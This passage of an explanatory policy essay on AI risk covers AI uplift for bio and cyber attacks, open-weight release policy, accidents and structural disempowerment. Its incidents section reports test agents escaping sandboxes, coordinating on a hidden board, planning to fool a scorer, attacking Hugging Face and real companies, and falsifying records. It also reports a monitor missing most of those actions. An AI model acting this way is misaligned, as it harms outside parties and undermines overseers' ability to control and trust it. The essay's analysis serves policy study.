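The definition is also ambiguous, because "without it" can mean without any AI or without one particular model. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the chance of an attack by 15% over the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but together the ten models about quadruple the chance of an attack.

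### What novices can do with AI's help

Nobody can responsibly test the whole chain, so researchers test parts of it with safe substitutes. The two most informative studies, both from February 2026, seem at first to conflict.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They had to solve hard problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several of the leading AI models of mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, novices with AI beat experts without it.

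The comparison with experts may overstate the novices' ability, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The groups were also small. Ten people did all the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, and 47 others did the programming tasks, usually one each. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, which suggests that novices could, with practice, get more from the same models than the study shows. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

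Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless one. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The rest could use the internet but not AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

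In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. This difference is too small to show that either group did better. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% in the AI group and 19% in the internet group, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The AI group did better in some ways. More of them grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), and they got further through almost every stage. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The estimate ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical skill by watching someone do it.

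The two results are consistent if AI in 2025 helped a great deal with knowledge and only modestly with production, as in the third column of the table. That is mildly reassuring, but less so than the laboratory trial's headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. On the other hand, they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find one, along with the materials.

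The most useful lesson for a regulator is probably which evidence to ask for. A developer's report that its model outscores virologists on a written test is evidence about only one step of an attack. Trials like Hong and colleagues' are slow and expensive, and companies release newer models before one finishes, so a government that waits for conclusive laboratory evidence about the current model will never have it.

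### Cyberattacks: old weaknesses, found faster

Cyberattacks also require a chain of steps, but failure sets the attacker back much less. Ruining a batch of cells loses someone days or weeks of work, while someone whose hacking agent fails can restart it or move on to another victim. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and AI lets a gang make 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 10, even if no attempt is cleverer than before.

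On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open-weight models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. They exploited old weaknesses, and the agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capabilities. But the AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure at once and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect.

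So the marginal risk comes mainly from the volume of attacks. That risk is still serious, since many organisations have been safe only because nobody had bothered to attack them. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. This is encouraging for an organisation with a competent security team, but less so for a primary school without one.

The evidence also changed quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that when the NCSC's chief executive launched its annual review on 3 November, officials could point to a surge in newly discovered flaws but not to a matching rise in their exploitation. The agency announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later.

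The figures from Japan are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counted 166 reports of data leaks caused by unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October (*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, 2026). The daily rate in October was about five times September's. There were 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

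However, the regulator's table doesn't mention AI, so its figure of 830 isn't a count of AI attacks. The claim that AI tools powered many of the attacks comes from press coverage such as *Double Trouble* (2026). The October count is also preliminary, and it leaves out banks and telecoms firms, which report elsewhere. When a company outsources its data handling, both the company and its contractor may report the same leak, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients could produce many reports. Still, a fivefold jump in a month is too large to dismiss as a quirk of reporting, and its timing matches what the NCSC saw in Britain.

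### Who gains more from the same tool?

AI that finds flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, depending on who finds them first. People in the field call this the balance between offence and defence.

Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders have historically had the advantage. For years, free programs have found flaws in software on a scale no human could match, for example by feeding it huge amounts of odd input until something breaks. Attackers could download these programs too, but the programs became mainly defensive tools because a system's owner has better access to it than an outsider and can run the tests before release. They don't claim that the adjustment was painless, since in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

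The same process seems to be under way with AI. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. In late October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, asked whether he had underestimated their dangers. The people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain after a month of alarming disclosures, and he took this as a sign that the system was working (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

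But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches the computers that need it, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested this in October. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

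David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is presumably that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker may not care if their agent crashes a hospital's server, but a hospital whose own agent crashes it suffers the kind of disruption it was trying to prevent.

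These views are compatible. Defenders may well come out ahead once everyone has updated their software, but a great many organisations could suffer badly before then. The policy dispute is largely about the period before those updates are in place.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones therefore matters for policy.

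In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index, scored about the same as the best closed models had half a year earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The estimates overlap, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

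On general ability the gap is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States banned American open-weight models to lengthen the gap, attackers could still download the best ones, because Kimi and GLM are both Chinese.

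The six-month gap also overstates how long attackers have to wait. It measures the time until everybody can use a capability without supervision, but determined criminals may have it sooner. Some buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, as the NCSC found, and others use prompts that bypass a closed model's safeguards.

### Thompson's case for extraordinary rules

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. He praised Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay and agreed that its account of jobs fitted the evidence so far, since unemployment was low and even radiologists were still in demand. But he disagreed with them about the dangers. General-purpose technologies always bring new risks, but AI seemed abnormal to him because, unlike cars, it can develop dangerous abilities that even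 its makers did not foresee.

Thompson wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal and have the government stop companies from selling products it judged too dangerous. He concluded that AI was abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan read this as support for such rules, but complain that he doesn't specify them.

His position is stronger than its vagueness suggests. If a company discovers only after training that its model is an excellent hacker, hospitals and water companies cannot have prepared for that particular model, so for a short time only the company can do anything about the danger. Something like this happened in April 2026, when two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing.

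Thompson also describes the fear that AI will improve itself beyond anyone's control, but his point about hackers and pathogens doesn't depend on it. Someone who dismisses recursive self-improvement can still want the government to be able to hold back a model that finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

### Kapoor and Narayanan: one dam or many defences

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that misuse is a real danger, but they object to extraordinary interventions, which are roughly precautionary restrictions on toolmakers that bypass normal lawmaking. They object in particular to relying on nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain dangerous AI.

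Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation would fail for AI. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI policy lacks that advantage because the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals match the leaders within months. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can delay the spread of a capability only by months, the urgent task is to prepare for everybody having it.

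A government that wanted more than months would have to go further and restrict open-weight models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and license new releases. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They recall that the American government once treated encryption as a dangerous technology, controlled its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released it. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking.

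Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A discovery that made powerful models cheap to train could suddenly defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared. Resilience uses many separate defences. For cyberattacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, and rewards for people who report flaws. For biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

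The argument about biology is persuasive because a would-be attacker needs physical materials, which are a bottleneck even if the AI isn't. But screening orders keeps dangerous materials away from people who might misuse them, which is nonproliferation at a later step and not quite resilience in the usual sense of withstanding harm and recovering from it. The real disagreement is about where to put the restriction, and a DNA supplier is often a better place for it than an AI company.

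Safeguards at AI companies can still help. In the invented example, a safeguard that halves the number of people who gain the knowledge and a check that halves the number who get the materials would together cut the expected attacks to a quarter. If the safeguard later fails, the check still works. Encryption is also a poor precedent for a narrow restriction of this kind, because ordinary people need encryption to protect themselves, while hardly anyone needs a chatbot's help to make a dangerous virus. Vaccine researchers would have a legitimate complaint, though, if a model refused to discuss their work.

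### What a few months are worth

The weakest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is the suggestion that a delay of months achieves little. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Six months is long enough for a company that maintains a browser or an operating system to find and fix many flaws.

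Hospitals may struggle to strengthen their defences because they run old equipment that they can't easily replace or switch off. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools and hospitals among the organisations at real risk. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems, and starts on the day a closed model first shows a new hacking ability. If open-weight models catch up in six months, the hospital is exposed for a year to anyone who downloads one. If they take twelve months, it is exposed for only six. A delay is more useful when defenders are slower, unless they are so slow that they have barely started when the delay ends.

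Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to act together, that the American government is bad at this, and that its record so far is underwhelming. They rightly conclude that it should improve, but that will take years, and meanwhile the defence they prefer does not exist in many of the places that need it.

Supporters of open models also reply that these models help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. That is true of a defence that everyone installs, but the same article notes that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a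 ransomware gang can.

Still, delaying a model helps only if people use the time to strengthen their defences. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush. If a government delays a model for six months and no hospital updates its systems, the same damage will come six months later. Governments would also have to repeat the delay for each new model, because each brings new abilities. Basic security lasts longer. Many of the recent attacks exploited old weaknesses, so an organisation that has replaced its old machines and knows what it has connected to the internet will be better protected against the next model too.

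A sensible policy would therefore fund resilience and use short delays in release to give it time to work. The two sides disagree less about this than they appear to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. For example, a developer could give software makers and hospital security teams access to a powerful model some months before selling it to everyone else. That would let defenders start preparing earlier without a ban on open-weight models, which no single country could enforce.

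Governments could help to determine how long such a delay should last by counting how many hospitals and schools have fixed their known weaknesses by the time an open-weight model catches up. If that number barely rises in six months, funding matters more than the delay.

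## Accidents: AI systems that fail or overstep without anyone intending harm

In an accident nobody wants the harm, unlike the break-in at the healthcare organisation in Argentina, where the AI model did what its user wanted. Accidents happen in two ways. Sometimes a system makes an error and people rely on it, as when a doctor trusts a wrong reading of a scan. Sometimes an agent oversteps, pursuing its task past a limit it should have respected, like a locksmith who can't open the right door and tries the neighbours'. More capable systems should make fewer errors, but a more capable agent can also get past more of the limits it should respect.

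### Errors that people rely on

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme caused some of the best-measured harm of any automated decision system. From 2015 the government used software to look for overpaid benefits. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If a student earned A$13,000 over the summer, then stopped working and claimed benefits, the software assigned A$500 of income to every fortnight and flagged the student for underreporting. The student then had to disprove the debt or pay it.

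When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The formula was too simple to count as AI, but more sophisticated software could have failed in the same way. Before the scheme, staff checked mismatches by hand and could ask employers for pay records. They also made mistakes, but they didn't repeat the same error across hundreds of thousands of cases.

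Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is the best-measured counterexample. In November 2026, Fortune reported on an analysis that compared more than 270 million driverless miles with the record of comparable human drivers and found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human driving counts as comparable. But even if the estimate for human drivers were double the true figure, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

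The same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and attempted fixes, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a viral clip of a Waymo trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets and says nobody was hurt. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

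A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be worse at a particular task. Several human drivers are unlikely to make the same wrong turn for the same reason, but every Waymo runs much the same software, so an error repeats until someone fixes it. The fix can then remove the error from the whole fleet at once.

The DMV's order suited this pattern because it took the cars off the roads where they had failed and left them on city streets. Banning them from all roads would have sent many passengers back to human drivers, who have more than five times as many injury crashes, according to Waymo's figures. Judging Waymo only by its average would have left road workers in danger. Accident policy has to compare an AI system, on each part of a job, with whoever would otherwise do it. Waymo does better than human drivers on city streets, while Robodebt did worse than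 the people who would otherwise have done its work.

The comparison also needs a lot of data. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 270 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. That is too few to show whether Waymo prevents fatal crashes as well as it prevents injuries.

### What agents did in 2026

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer that was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. But agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software.

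*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But a paper they had read about the test led them to believe that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They began to study ways of fooling the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained.

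Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One agent reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead after another posted the word GO.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents looked for loopholes, kept going when a task was impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI also made mistakes. It did not run its monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests, and later found that doing so would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand what that meant. Staff rebuilt the shared service, which wiped the board, but the agents had made another by 8 July. OpenAI linked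 the attack to its models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three break-ins by Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In each case the model was looking for a flag in a fictional scenario and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

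- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model checked whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when researchers reran the episode, it usually carried on.
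- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from the middle of the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more willing to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The company now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no aims beyond the exercise.

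Part of the cause may have been Anthropic's decision to leave out some training exercises it had designed for the final Mythos 5. These exercises set impossible tasks and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. Anthropic left them out partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and partly because employees found a version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake.

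Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

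The strangest case did little damage. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, but the police learned of it only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

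Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other cases of minimal impact, such as a model bypassing a fee to reach data. Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, where Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That doesn't seem to explain the false tip well, because nothing had blocked the model. Its instructions called for an action on a page where it should have taken none.

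### Engineering failure or early loss of control?

Many security professionals see familiar mistakes in these incidents. McKerchar says in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about an attacker, and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, similarly attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. Chan, reporting for the Associated Press, quotes an expert who is not surprised that an AI system with a goal and freedom to act does things its makers did not expect, and who recommends better governance of the organisations behind the models.

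Good evidence supports this reading. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT. Serious cases also seem rare. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad as the four incidents.

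OpenAI itself takes a darker view, calling the attack a "warning shot" and saying that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The Claude models used access that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox the company had tested by combining unknown flaws. Some of these agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. Others risked failing their tasks so that the group could learn something. Fortune (2026) adds that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not measure its abilities with confidence.

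On both readings, training rewarded the wrong things. They differ on whether ordinary fixes will keep working as agents become more capable, a question that evidence could settle.

| What to watch | Ordinary engineering failure | Early loss of control | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models after fixes | Overstep less, even as they grow more capable | Overstep in new ways that the fixes miss | In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, and two newer models in 31% and 33% |
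| Notice that a target is real or off limits | Agents stop | Agents carry on | Opus 4.7 attacked much less often; Mythos 5 needed unambiguous proof |
| Aims | Only the assigned task | Access or resources for later use | Only the task in Anthropic's cases; some of OpenAI's agents gathered access for the group |
| Concealment | None, or aimed at an automatic scorer | Aimed at people | None in Anthropic's cases; almost always aimed at the scorer in OpenAI's |
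| Shutdown | Works at modest cost | Agents evade it | Worked, but agents had rebuilt their message board after an earlier clean-up |

The results in the top row are hard to interpret because the newer models did severe harm only when they stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic can't be sure how these models would behave in a real system that looked like a test.

Nobody lost control in the full sense in 2026, because regaining it was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI stopped the runs. The evidence so far better supports the engineering reading of the causes. But that reading assumes that somebody will notice a failure in time, and OpenAI did not. Anthropic's test of one of its own monitors is also worrying. Shown the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions,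 because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The agents tampered with records to influence the scorer, but people might have relied on the same records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. These entries were small, obvious tests, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. If agents began falsifying records to mislead the staff who could shut them down, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the more worrying interpretation.

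Rules that require developers to isolate dangerous tests, monitor them and notify victims are worth having under either reading, so a government can adopt them before the dispute is settled. The dispute matters more for deciding whether to let a company train a much more capable model before the company can show that it catches this behaviour.

### Liability, testing and incident reports

Liability works by making the company that could have prevented an accident pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $500 million of damage. On average it saves $5 million, so a company that would have to pay the damages will buy it. But a company with only $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss without the safeguard is $1 million, and skipping the safeguard is cheaper. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive, but only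 up to the sum an insurer can pay.

Courts would also have to divide the blame, as they routinely do. In the Claude cases, the outside partner built the faulty tests, while Anthropic trained the models and ran them without the usual safeguards. Liability is less useful for harms as small as the false tip. The Philadelphia police would have almost nothing to claim for, and a duty to tell them within days would have helped them more.

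Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 was this reckless, because the company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated. It has since added one. Safety testing usually improves this way, with a new test added after each failure.

Incident reports, which some laws now require, spread those lessons to other companies. This worked well in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic made its own disclosure within ten days of OpenAI's, then kept searching and found a break-in from January that nobody had noticed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, now lists several of these cases, but it depends on what companies and journalists publish.

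Early reports can be wrong, as Anthropic's was. Initial coverage of the Hugging Face attack, including The Decoder's, also described it as an attempt to steal test answers, which the investigators later found was not the main motive. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Wijk and colleagues came close to providing one, but they had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI agreed the questions with them and could remove confidential material. Their remit did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Unlike air-crash investigators, they also needed the company's invitation, and they acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

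Liability, testing and incident reports all work best when failures are frequent and people survive them. Waymo's injury record is informative because there have been enough crashes to count, but its record on deaths is still limited. There would be no record for an accident that could kill millions of people. No one could compensate the dead, and larger damages add no deterrence once they exceed what the company owns, so a developer that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion accident has no further financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion one.

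For harms like these, the law has to penalise or stop dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, as it does when police arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anybody. California's DMV did this when it took Waymo's cars off the freeways, although by the company's account they had injured nobody in the construction zones.

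## Structural harms: concentrated power, lost work and declining human influence

California could order Waymo's cars off the freeways because one company ran them and people could see what the cars had done wrong. Structural harms are harder to regulate because they rarely have both a single responsible company and a visible error. Two groups worry about these harms, for different reasons.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and many civil rights organisations start from injustice that exists today. A typical example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have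 raised their share of the extra help from about 18% to 47%. Gebru and these organisations also object to police use of face recognition, to the working conditions of people who label training data, and to the power of the few companies that own most of the computers used for AI.

The other group starts from humanity's long-run position and asks whether people will still be able to steer their economies and governments in fifty years. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) attributes the split partly to philosophy. Prominent writers on existential risk often hold views such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, and some people who work on present harms find those views irrelevant or objectionable.

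Both groups have reason to support limits on mass surveillance and monopolies, but they disagree about AI that works well. Suppose a city replaces its benefits officers with a system that treats every applicant fairly and makes fewer mistakes. People in the first group may be satisfied if applicants can appeal and the officers find other work. People in the second group may worry more because the system works, since the city no longer has officers who could refuse an unjust order and will be tempted to replace its police too. Conversely, better pay for data labellers would matter a great deal to the first group but would do little for humanity's long-run position.

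### Losing influence without a revolt

Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers tell them to, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that their dependence on people may matter more. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

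AI could weaken human influence first in the economy. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. A company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose to a rival that doesn't. AI systems can also run all night, and an employer can copy them without paying payroll tax or a minimum wage. Even the expectation of replacement has an effect, because a hospital that expects AI to read its scans in ten years will train fewer radiologists and will then need the AI.

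People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. Suppose wages start at 60% of a country's income and grow by 2% a year, while all other income grows by 10%. After 30 years, wages are 81% higher but make up only about 13% of total income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford the basics.

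Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people, and many think such governments can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might resemble one. If machines also did the work of the police and the army, the government would no longer have to worry that its forces would refuse to fire on a crowd.

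Culture could also change as AI systems write more of what people read and serve as companions to more people. In the past, movements that destroyed their own followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems can pass on an idea even if it has no living followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would shift the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it, just as its own reasons to listen to them were weakening. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich from AI could spend their money lobbying against the tax.

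Gradual disempowerment can happen slowly and without any AI system rebelling. In the slow takeover, agents hid problems and worked around a shutdown order, but here every system may do exactly what its owner asks. The argument does depend on AI replacing people. If AI remains a tool that makes human workers more productive, companies and governments will go on needing people, and the central mechanism never starts. Showing that AI will never replace most people would therefore go a long way towards refuting the argument, but showing only that replacement will be slow would not.

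### When institutions break instead

Gradual disempowerment could end with institutions that run smoothly and no longer serve anyone. Other researchers fear that institutions will stop working.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk builds up as smaller disruptions weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

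She considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. But Covid-19 also supports the objection, because most economies and supply chains recovered from it within a few years.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how harms could make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. In this model, some harms worsen others mainly by reducing a society's ability to deal with them. In an invented example, a government agency faces 60 serious cyberattacks a month and can handle 100. It could still cope if attacks rose to 90, or if unemployment drained its budget and cut its capacity to 70. If both happened, 20 attacks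 a month would go unanswered.

Bales argues that inequality could do similar damage by shielding the people with the most power to act from the problems. A politician who uses a private hospital may not notice that the public one has shut down. At worst, a society weakened this way could come under the control of a tiny elite, hand its main decisions to competing AI systems, or fail to stop a takeover that a healthier society would have stopped. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study, and deliberately sets aside most of the ways AI might help. That is reasonable for exploring a danger, but a government can't use the paper to judge how likely the danger is.

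A government could also fail without any AI system gaining power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to see what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. Suppose all the bakeries in a town let AI systems order their flour, and the systems settle on the same cheap supplier. The supplier goes bankrupt, but the managers' screens still show deliveries on the way, and the town has no bread for a week. The residents have lost some control over their food supply even though no AI system has gained it.

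This idea is much wider than the usual one, in which AI systems escape human control. It applies even though the managers could switch the ordering systems off at any time. It is so wide that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, as Chin and colleagues accept. Inspectors can use it to decide what to check. For example, they can ask a bakery who would notice that the flour had stopped coming, and whether that person could telephone another mill.

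### Seizing power with obedient machines

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Coup plotters usually need many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse.

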